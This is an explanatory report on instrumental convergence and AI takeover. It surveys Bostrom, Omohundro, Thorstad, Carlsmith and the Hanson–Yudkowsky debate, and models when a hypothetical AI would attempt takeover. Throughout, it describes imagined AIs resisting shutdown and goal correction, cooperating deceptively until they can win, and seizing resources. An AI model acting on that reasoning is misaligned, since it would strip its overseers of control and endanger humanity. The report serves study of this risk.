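# Would a far more capable AI try to take over the world? The dispute over which goals lead to resource capture

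## Why might an AI want to take over the world, whatever its goals?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will find the same few things useful, such as survival and resources. Some researchers conclude that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would probably try to take over the world, almost regardless of what its designers wanted from it. Others reply that many aims would give an AI no reason to take over, or that engineers' training methods are unlikely to produce aims that would. The modern argument dates from about 2008, and philosophers were still publishing on it in 2026.

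Two imaginary AIs are equally capable, and each is alone in its own world. Each has a large lead, meaning an advantage in capability so great that it could probably overcome all opposition, human or artificial. One wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and the other wants to know whether a particular mathematical conjecture is true. Would either leave people in control?

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The machine would have reason to act against people even if it didn't dislike them, because they use land, metal and electricity that could go into paperclips, and because they might switch it off.

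An AI with the goal of settling a mathematical conjecture is harder to judge. Its goal seems to have an end, because it may one day find a proof or a counterexample. Until then, though, more computers would speed up its search, and anyone who unplugged it would stop the search. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

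### What the terms mean

In this debate, an AI "wants" paperclips if its choices reliably favour more paperclips, whether or not it feels anything. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) called a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed, whatever the goal and whatever the machinery inside.

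An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Someone saving up for a year of sailing wants the money instrumentally, and would stop saving if she were given a boat and a year's provisions. The paperclip AI likewise wants steel mills only as long as they lead to paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an AI could be highly intelligent in his sense without seeing that its goal is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that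 will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom adds that even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

He allows some exceptions. A mind needs enough memory to hold very complex motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which minds are possible. It leaves open which goals engineers will actually produce, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

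Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control over the world's future that humans cannot reverse. An AI that commanded every army's weapons and that nobody could switch off would have taken over, even if it then governed well. Resource capture means taking control of so much energy, matter, computing equipment or money that others go without, as when an AI diverts most of a continent's electricity to its own data centres. Either can happen without the other, since people might be able to take the electricity back, and an AI that had taken over might leave people plenty of resources.

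An upload is a copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and reproduce its structures in software, preserving the person's memory and personality. An upload of a retired schoolteacher would remember her pupils and presumably still care what became of them. Uploads matter here because their goals would have an identifiable source. Bostrom expects that an upload might inherit the original person's motives, but warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

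### The argument, step by step

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the same idea four years later but objected to the word "drive", because nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing one helps most adults with whatever else they want from life.

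The argument starts from an agent that wants X, at least partly in the future, and picks whichever action it expects to produce the most X. Economists say such an agent maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Omohundro gave a reason to think that advanced AIs would come close to this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by his own standards. An AI able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to find and repair such inconsistencies. Bostrom is more reserved, since an agent may lose little by keeping some incoherent beliefs if nobody is exploiting it.

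Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), objects that no physical machine can maximise utility exactly, because the computation is intractable. A system may push towards an outcome in familiar circumstances without searching for every way to achieve it. She imagines a machine with a huge number of fixed reflexes that reliably tidies a house and has no tendency to become anything more ambitious. The steps that follow apply to AIs at the other end of her spectrum, which seek out and seize opportunities.

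An agent that wants X has a reason to survive, because it can't go on producing X once somebody unplugs it. The standard example is a chess robot that wants to win as many games as possible against good players. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic that a robot that plays no chess once it is off should try to stay on. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that if the robot believes its owner will keep trying to unplug it, stopping the owner for good becomes useful, and a utility function that counts only chess games attaches no penalty to murder. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that agents would care "instrumentally to some degree" about survival under a fairly wide range of conditions. A program that can copy itself also has little reason to protect any particular machine, as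 long as something with its goals carries on.

Keeping those goals intact is therefore useful too, perhaps more so than bodily survival. Suppose engineers want to alter the chess robot so that it also plays checkers. The robot would then play less chess, which is worse by its present standards, so it has a reason to resist. Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into an agent that wants Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. He considered this good news, because a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) that began friendly would not deliberately rid itself of friendliness. By the same reasoning, one that began with a harmful goal would have a reason to resist later correction. An agent might, however, adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trade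 with it, and Omohundro notes that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals.

Information helps because an agent that knows more about the world tends to make better decisions. Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as the expected value of the best decision with it, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. In the standard model, this value is never negative, and it is zero if the information would never change what the agent does. But learning takes time, energy and storage, so an agent with reliable advisers may prefer to know little itself. The argument therefore implies that an AI will gather useful information. It doesn't cover curiosity for its own sake, which would be a final goal. Bostrom extends the reasoning to better thinking and better technology, both of which let an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs.

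The case for takeover rests mainly on resources, because nearly any project goes better with more energy, matter, space and computing power. The chess robot could use faster computers, and money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro concludes that it would have reason to break into other machines and rob banks. Agents can clash over resources even when their goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

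Bostrom thinks an AI with mature technology would keep acquiring resources even if it had no need for social status, which he grants explains much of human acquisition. He argues that expansion would take so few resources that even a slight benefit would justify it. A single successful launch of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds, could open up a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody lives there already. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet and to build computers that work out how best to run it. Critics dispute how many goals this reasoning applies to. The hardest cases for it are satiable goals, which a small amount of resources satisfies almost completely.

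People hold resources and might switch the AI off or rewrite its goals, so an AI powerful enough to end their control would often gain by doing so. A weaker AI might give no sign of this. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi cooperates with people while cooperation yields the most digits, then turns on them once it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity. If he is right, years of good conduct from an AI that could not have won a conflict would be weak evidence about what it would do once it could.

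Even someone who accepts every step needs two more premises to predict a catastrophe, according to the philosopher Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they release an AI, that training has removed its tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman AI that valued power would endanger humanity. Human loss of power might itself be the catastrophe, or the AI might use its power to pursue ruinous final goals, or it might kill or enslave people to protect that power. Tarsney defends a limited form of instrumental convergence and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

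Not every goal would lead an AI to seek more resources, greater intelligence or its own survival. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the reference pages of an online forum on AI and rationality, lists the goals of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. It adds the case of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to leave the universe to the stronger. Such goals show that the argument does not apply to every goal, but they do not weaken it much, because they are odd and developers have little reason to build a product around them.

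### Three claims of increasing strength

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence has two parts, joined by the word "implying". Certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, implying that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the two parts separately and adds a stronger claim, which he thinks the case for catastrophe needs. His names for the three are these:

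- Goal Realization: several things would help with a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The reason for the third entry is clearest in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad takes as his model. In this version, powerful AI agents will become possible, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Agents with the goals people would want them to have will be much harder to build than agents that lack those goals but still look attractive to use. Some of the agents that lack those goals will seek power over humans, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all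 power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The last steps would not follow if the agents sought only a little extra power.

Thorstad uses money, a form of power, as his example. He admits that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and although he may sometimes compromise on these, he would not abandon them even for a great gain. Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents with several goals at once will actually do. It does not follow from Goal Realization, which covers only what would help with a given goal.

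Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also concerns how far an agent would go in pursuing a goal. Most people pursue money sometimes, but far fewer do so at serious expense to others, as a bank robber does, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. People hold back partly because they doubt they would succeed, but Thorstad thinks most would also find world domination rather unappealing. An AI that rented more computing time than its task required would therefore be evidence for Goal Pursuit, but very little evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

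Thorstad's other final goals, however, keep him from robbing the bank. He wants other people to do well, for its own sake. An AI has such goals only if something put them there. Omohundro's chess robot has the same use for the money, and it robs the bank because nothing in its goals counts against robbery. Omohundro concluded that designers should build concern for others into the machines' utility functions, and that society should create laws and enforcement for machines, like those that usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm.

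This reply limits what one can learn about AIs from the restraint of ordinary people. It does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an AI may well get scruples from its developers or from the human writing it learns from. Those scruples need not be perfect. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have a goal nobody wants it to have, but it would threaten no one. For a disaster, the AI must either give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. The size of the possible gain matters, because a scruple that stops an AI from robbing a bank vault might not stop it from taking a galaxy, unless the AI refuses certain acts however much it would gain.

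### Where people part ways

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what the AI wants, how many possible goals favour takeover, what training selects for, and whether any AI will have a large lead.

Grace stresses the content of the goals, since an AI that is easy to satisfy, or that cares only about the near future, may have no use for control of everything. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks how many goals favour takeover. He accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, while the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems that seem to support the opposite view. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid counting goals by deriving its first claim from premises about an agent's persistence, without assuming any distribution over goals. Thorstad emphasises training, which he expects to give a capable AI enough moral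 understanding to avoid the worst goals.

Bostrom puts the most weight on an AI's lead over its rivals. He links unlimited resource acquisition to an AI with no serious rivals, because competitors of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways he says nobody yet fully understands. Tarsney, who is generally cautious about the argument, also finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

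## What difference does a large lead make?

An AI like Bostrom's pi calculator may cooperate with people only until it expects a takeover to succeed. A large lead raises the chance of success, but whether that changes the AI's behaviour depends on how much it already gets by cooperating.

Let a successful takeover be worth 1 by the AI's own standards, and a failed attempt 0. Cooperation is worth c, somewhere in between, and the AI believes an attempt would succeed with probability p. The expected utility of an attempt is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is simply p. An agent that cares only about outcomes therefore attempts a takeover when

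p > c

and cooperates when p is less than c.

The two AIs from the start of the report could be near opposite ends of this scale. If people let the paperclip AI run a few factories, it would get only a tiny fraction of the paperclips it could make from a planet, so its c might be 0.001. The AI that wants to settle a conjecture could do fairly well on a computer that people lend it, so its c might be 0.9. These values are only illustrative, but with values this far apart, the two AIs could respond very differently to the same odds.

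| Chance of success | Paperclip AI (c = 0.001) | Conjecture AI (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | attempts takeover | cooperates |
| p = 0.5 | attempts takeover | cooperates |
| p = 0.99 | attempts takeover | attempts takeover |

The paperclip AI attempts a takeover even with a 1% chance of success. The conjecture AI doesn't attempt one at 50%, but it does at 99%, even though its expected gain is only 0.09. Its contentment protects people only while an attempt has more than a 10% chance of failing.

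This result can change if the AI loses an amount k by attempting a takeover, whether or not it wins, because fighting uses up resources or because the AI objects to lying and killing. It then attempts a takeover only when p − k > c. At p = 0.99, a k of 0.1 is enough to stop the conjecture AI, while the paperclip AI would go ahead at any k below 0.989. The calculation does not apply to an agent that refuses certain acts whatever the gain.

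If failure is punished, so that it is worth −f instead of 0, the AI needs p to exceed (c + f)/(1 + f). With f = 9, the paperclip AI's threshold rises from 0.001 to just over 0.9, and the conjecture AI's from 0.9 to 0.99. So the threat of a terrible defeat can restrain even a very ambitious AI, as long as defeat is a real possibility. The threat weakens as p approaches 1, but an objection to the means does not.

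### What else has to be true of the AI

Many programs never weigh takeover as an option, so the inequality doesn't apply to them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits his argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. He focuses less than some earlier writers on one actor dominating the world, and argues that humanity can lose power through the combined effect of many separate bids for it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, then raised this to over 10% in May 2022.

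In a 2025 essay, the second in a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith says he was too vague about instrumental convergence in some of his earlier work. He sorts the conditions for an AI to seek power into three groups, which concern its agency, its motives and its incentives.

The agency conditions concern planning. The AI must be able to search for plans, and planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model, for example, might be able to plan but produce text without following a plan of its own. The AI must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider plans for seizing power. A person asked to fetch coffee would not normally consider such plans.

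To have a motive to seek power, an AI must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions or come close, because they want AIs that can carry out a scientific experiment or run a company. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future, but he thinks training might produce them by accident. For instance, an AI that learned to avoid harm might interpret this as minimising harm for all time.

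The incentive conditions compare the AI's best way of seizing power with its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job compared with how much she wants the money on those terms (c in the calculation above), how strongly she objects to lying and stealing (k), and how much she fears being caught (f).

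A large lead removes most of these considerations. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk relies on an AI that can take over very easily and by many different routes. If takeover is that easy, fear of failure no longer deters the AI. If there are many routes, its objections to particular means constrain it less, because an AI that refuses to lie may find a plan that involves no lying, or only deceptions it doesn't classify as lies. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. If the AI can get round its objections in this way, k falls towards zero, and even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to motivate it to try.

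A related post of his, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, discusses an example of Bostrom's in which an AI has to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that it has done so. The extra certainty is worth almost nothing to the AI, so the story makes sense only if takeover takes almost no effort or risk.

Even a very capable AI might have to sacrifice things it values to take over. You might gladly accept a peaceful, prosperous kingdom as a gift, but have no use for it if you could get it only by bombing it flat. Or you might want to spend the week with your family and also make one paperclip. You would hardly leave home for a month of hacking and building tiny robots just to be surer of making the paperclip. As *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out, one can always suppose that the AI is powerful enough to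 take the kingdom undamaged and keep its family life as well, but this assumes still more capability. So predicting a takeover by a nearly satisfied AI requires more than a 99% chance that it would win. Winning must also give it something it wants without sacrificing much else it cares about.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on leads

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether one AI could gain such a large lead. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

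Yudkowsky held that an AI will at some point become good enough at AI design to improve itself repeatedly, and will then become enormously more capable. He imagined one that had just gained a decisive advantage and did not share human values. He supposed that sharing its technology and trading would be worth 10 units to it, while taking over the universe would be worth 1,000. If failure is worth nothing, any chance of success above 1% justifies attempting a takeover. He asked Hanson whether an AI that alone possessed nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules) would take over the world or trade with it.

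Hanson replied that if an "unfriendly" AI meant one that saw itself in a total war, then of course it would fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined the word. Elsewhere he agreed that if a single AI could outgrow everyone else within days, and nobody could prevent others from building one, the only reasonable strategy would be to build the first one oneself and make sure of its goals. But he found it hard to believe that an AI could gain such a large lead.

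Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, including better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected leads to stay modest where information leaks, where competitors share standards, and where they buy from one another. The form of life we belong to seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists did not wipe out everyone else, mainly, he argued, because information about their methods leaked.

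Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had only slightly sped up Engelbart's own engineering, whereas an AI that improves AI design makes itself a better designer. He distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody can win everything, even if competitors keep secrets. With the second, a secretive competitor can pull ahead and dominate, but sharing prevents this. With the third, whoever makes the next discovery can take over, even if competitors have shared everything they know. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second kind and AI to the third.

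They also disagreed about speed. Hanson understood the claim to be that an AI could go from unimportant to dominant in about a week. He estimated that this would take about sixty doublings of its capability, far more than most AI researchers or growth economists would expect. Yudkowsky said his argument would work just as well if the process took two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might then have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard-of.

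#### Would competing AIs gamble?

In a chapter called "Evolved Desires", Hanson considered what creatures would want after long competition. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, had argued that each lineage would value resources in proportion to how much it had. Such a lineage would be indifferent between a 1% chance of owning everything and a certain 1% share, and might easily start a war over the solar system.

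Hanson thought that natural selection would make creatures far more cautious. A lineage's resources are multiplied by some factor r in each period, so its final total is the product of those factors, r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N. If the periods are independent and N is large, then for a wide range of attitudes to the final total, the best policy maximises the expected value of something close to log r in each period. Creatures that follow this policy value every doubling equally and strongly avoid any loss that would leave them with almost nothing.

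How a lineage values resources can greatly change c, the chance of winning it needs before war is worthwhile. Suppose it owns 1% of all resources, and would own all of them if it won a war and 0.01% if it lost. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, c is about 0.01. If it values their logarithm, c is 0.5, because its current share is halfway between defeat and victory on that scale. In the logarithmic case, if defeat meant extinction, it would fight only if it were certain to win.

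Shulman objected that the universe is finite, so winning the solar system could be decisive, leaving no later periods in which losses compound. Hanson replied that creatures would have to be rather confident that this was the last such conflict. Yudkowsky added that selection can act only on behaviour. An agent that simply wants as many copies of itself as possible will also be cautious while gambles repeat, so selection cannot favour an agent that values the logarithm of that number for its own sake. The two agents would behave differently only at a final gamble.

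Hanson's argument gives a reason to expect restraint from AIs that might lose, but much less reason to expect it from an AI that is almost certain to win. Yudkowsky made a similar point about "satisficers", agents that are content once an outcome is good enough. He thought they would be less of a threat in a competitive world, since they would take over only if they knew they could win, or if sharing control seriously endangered whatever satisfied them.

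#### Trade and law

Hanson had more faith in institutions. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", he said that economists understand quite well how agents cooperate even when they are thoroughly selfish, and that such agents might spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but not vastly more. He added that AIs could earn trust in ways people can't, such as letting others inspect their minds to prove they are honest.

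Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would be good at cooperating with each other, and that worried him. They could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code. He feared they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". Trade among AIs would then be peaceful but would leave people with nothing.

In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson conceded that future societies would not enforce laws that gave nearly all income to a few survivors from our time. He expected them to enforce more limited rights, for instance to land or sunlight, just to keep the peace among themselves. Unproductive survivors would then receive only a tiny fraction of the world's income, but that would be plenty to live on in so rich a world. Yudkowsky wanted him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would overturn laws that favoured the old owners. Hanson said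 he would consider writing a separate post about it.

His answer holds only if AIs need property law to deal with each other and can't exclude people from it without weakening their own rights. That is possible where many AIs have similar power. A single AI with a large lead has no equals, so it needs no law to protect it from them.

#### What would a winner do?

Yudkowsky wrote that some possible agents would neither kill people nor tell them how to live, even if they could rule everything. But he expected a paperclip maximiser to behave as Bostrom's does and use even the atoms in human bodies. He thought rapid self-improvement would by default produce an AI that its builders had not understood well enough, and whose values would shift as it changed itself and then become permanently fixed.

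"Not Taking Over the World" asked Hanson what he would do if someone handed him unlimited power. Doing nothing would also be a choice, since it would leave people sick and poor. Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring that makes its wearer invincible. He would take the ring himself if he thought somebody worse was about to grab it and no deal was possible. He knew the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would look for good advisers and avoid sudden moves.

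Hanson's caution, like Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank, is poor evidence about an AI that lacks human values. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky argued that an arbitrary AI with a large lead would leave people in charge. They debated again, in person, in 2011, and the book ends with a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky returned to how quickly an AI might improve itself.

### Would a secure AI leave people alone?

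A large lead might make an AI safer in one respect. An AI that would disempower people only because they could switch it off has no reason to do so once they can't. Yudkowsky observed that someone with unlimited power cannot claim to need to watch and restrain others.

A larger lead raises both sides of the inequality. It raises p, because the AI is more likely to win, and c, because people can do less to an AI that cooperates. If the conjecture AI's c rose from 0.9 to 0.995 as its lead grew, even a 99% chance of success would no longer be high enough for it to choose a takeover.

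People who cannot defeat the AI themselves may still be able to build another AI that can. Suppose that, if the first AI left them alone, they had a 1% chance each decade of building such a rival. The first AI's chance of going a thousand years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. That risk gives an AI that wants to guard a proof forever a reason to act while it is still ahead, but an AI that only wants to settle a conjecture and expects to finish within days needn't worry about it.

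The AI could deal with this threat without killing or impoverishing anyone. Permanent control of the factories that make advanced computer chips might be enough. That would be a takeover if nobody could ever reverse it and it let the AI decide the world's future, but people might keep nearly everything else they own. So an easily satisfied AI that wants security could have a reason to take over but little reason to capture resources.

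Security makes little difference to the paperclip AI. Even if it had no reason to fear people, it would still want the resources they use, and it could build over them to get those resources. Hanson said during the debate that when a person steps on an ant, the ant might see a total war, while the person is barely trying.

### A lead over whom?

The takeover argument requires an AI to have a lead over everyone who might resist, whereas people who say an AI company has a lead usually mean a lead over other companies. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI has one of these only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the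 rest of civilisation combined. A model a year ahead of its competitors could fall far short of this.

Two measures help show whether one developer is pulling away: how often a different company's model takes first place, and how many months freely downloadable models trail the best ones. Frequent changes and a short delay would suggest that information is leaking as Hanson expected, and would be evidence against a single company's AI winning outright. They would not be evidence that people could still control all the companies' AIs, since those AIs might all be moving ahead of people at the same pace.

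In 2026, people still disagreed about how much AI was already speeding up AI research. A large speed-up would support Yudkowsky's picture of one runaway leader only if the developer that achieved it could keep competitors from getting it too. If all the developers got it within months, the gaps between them might stay small while the gap between AIs and people widened.

Carlsmith describes a broader danger he calls global vulnerability, in which humanity keeps its power only because AIs choose not to seize it or because people actively restrict what the AIs can do. The extreme case is a single AI that could defeat everyone. He thinks people may well be able to avoid that case, but that global vulnerability looks much harder to avoid if AI development continues unabated.

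An alliance of AIs would have to divide what it won, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that this probably leaves each member with less for its own goals. The smaller share might not deter them. If ten AIs shared the world equally, success would be worth 0.1 to the paperclip AI instead of 1. With cooperation still worth 0.001, it would join any attempt with more than a 1% chance of success. For the conjecture AI, a tenth of the world's computers might be almost as good as all of them.

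Greater intelligence may also bring less power than the argument assumes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects to Bostrom's claim that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a more accurate comparison. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate.

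## Would an AI that wanted only information leave the world alone?

The conjecture AI had a c of 0.9 because it could get most of what it wanted from a borrowed computer. Other AIs that want information may be much harder to satisfy. Imagine four biologists interested in the same valley. Anna wants to know whether a certain orchid grows there, and will go home when she finds out. Ben wants to know as much as possible about everything, including the valley. Carla wants her instrument's screen to show the word "found", by whatever means. David wants to watch the valley exactly as it would be if he had never come.

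An AI could want to learn the answer to one question, to know as much as possible, to have certain inputs or internal states, or to observe an undisturbed world. Pursuing these goals would take very different amounts of energy, matter and computing power.

### Information as a means to other goals

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that reasons by the ordinary rules of probability. The agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway, so it can't expect to do worse. In symbols, with a for an action, s for a signal and u for utility:

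E[maxₐ E(u | a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E(u | a)

The left side is the expected utility of seeing the signal and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without seeing it. The theorem assumes that getting the signal does not itself lower the agent's utility and that nobody else behaves differently because the agent has seen it.

Suppose a mining AI can dig only one mine. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the ore is to the north and a 40% chance that it is to the south, and it gets a payoff of 1 for digging at the right site. A survey points to the right site 80% of the time.

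| Where the ore is | Where the survey points | Probability | Payoff from digging north regardless | Payoff from following the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| north | south | 0.12 | 1 | 0 |
| south | south | 0.32 | 0 | 1 |
| south | north | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The survey raises the expected payoff by 0.2, so the AI would give up as much as 0.2 to get it. A survey that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because north would remain the better bet even when the survey pointed south. A perfect survey would raise the expected payoff to 1, a gain of 0.4, so no information about the two sites can be worth more than that.

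With one mine at stake, that ceiling would stop the AI from building a giant computer to study geology, but the ceiling rises with the stakes. If the paperclip AI were choosing between two plans for a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, raising its chance of picking the better plan by a thousandth could be worth as much to it as a hundred million stars. Tarsney counts both information and resources as ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals.

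Brian Tomasik gives an extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). He imagines an uncontrolled AI that uses all its resources for physics research, to find out whether there is a button that would give it astronomically more utility than any other outcome. Even a tiny chance that the button exists could justify this research if the gain in utility were large enough.

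### The answer to one question

In Minsky's example, an AI consumes the Earth to settle the Riemann hypothesis. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI with the same goal turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. This includes the atoms in people's bodies, even those of the people who wanted the answer.

An AI that wanted only to answer a question in mathematics could still affect the whole planet, because computers need energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

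A one-gigawatt data centre working at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. The data centre would need about 12 billion years to match one second of work by a computer using the Sun's full output. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum, but the ratio is the same if both machines are equally inefficient.

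How much the AI would gain from a star depends on how it searches. Suppose it tries every possible proof in order of length, and each try requires a single erasure. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. In a year, the AI could try everything up to about 120 bits long with the data centre, or about 180 with the Sun's entire output. The gain is some 58 bits, or about seven characters of ordinary text. A more intelligent search might make much better use of the energy, but an AI capable of one might also need less energy.

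Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so it doesn't cap the amount of computing that a given supply of energy allows. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use much less energy per step. It would have to run slowly and store its intermediate results, and correcting errors would still mean erasing something. The limit also falls with temperature, so at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, each erasure could use a hundredth of the energy it needs at room temperature. Savings like these would let the AI do more with a star as well as with a borrowed computer, so it could still gain by capturing more energy.

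If the AI could find the answer within a week on the borrowed computer, capturing the Sun would save it only a few days. A question it can't settle is more troubling. A long enough calculation could find a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis if the hypothesis is false. But if it is true and can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, the search could go on forever, and the AI might always have a use for another computer.

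Finding a proof should remove most of that demand, because a computer can check a fully formal proof line by line with few resources. If each check had a one-in-a-million chance of missing a mistake, and the checks failed independently, the chance that three checks would all miss it would be one in 10¹⁸. After that, more checking would be worth as little to the AI as rechecking a single paperclip was to Bostrom's paperclip AI.

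### As much knowledge as possible

The best-developed theory of an AI with knowledge as its final goal builds on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it exactly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the rewards with the goal of exploring the world completely and optimally, so the agent needs no teacher to reward it.

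An agent that wants rewards has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring for something better, which is an old problem in AI. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this dilemma, because it achieves its goal by exploring.

In that interview, Orseau also described a flaw in the 2011 agent, which looked for observations it didn't expect. This works in a world without randomness, where the agent learns from every unexpected observation because it always rules out some wrong hypotheses. But in a random world, the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, because it could never predict the next flicker.

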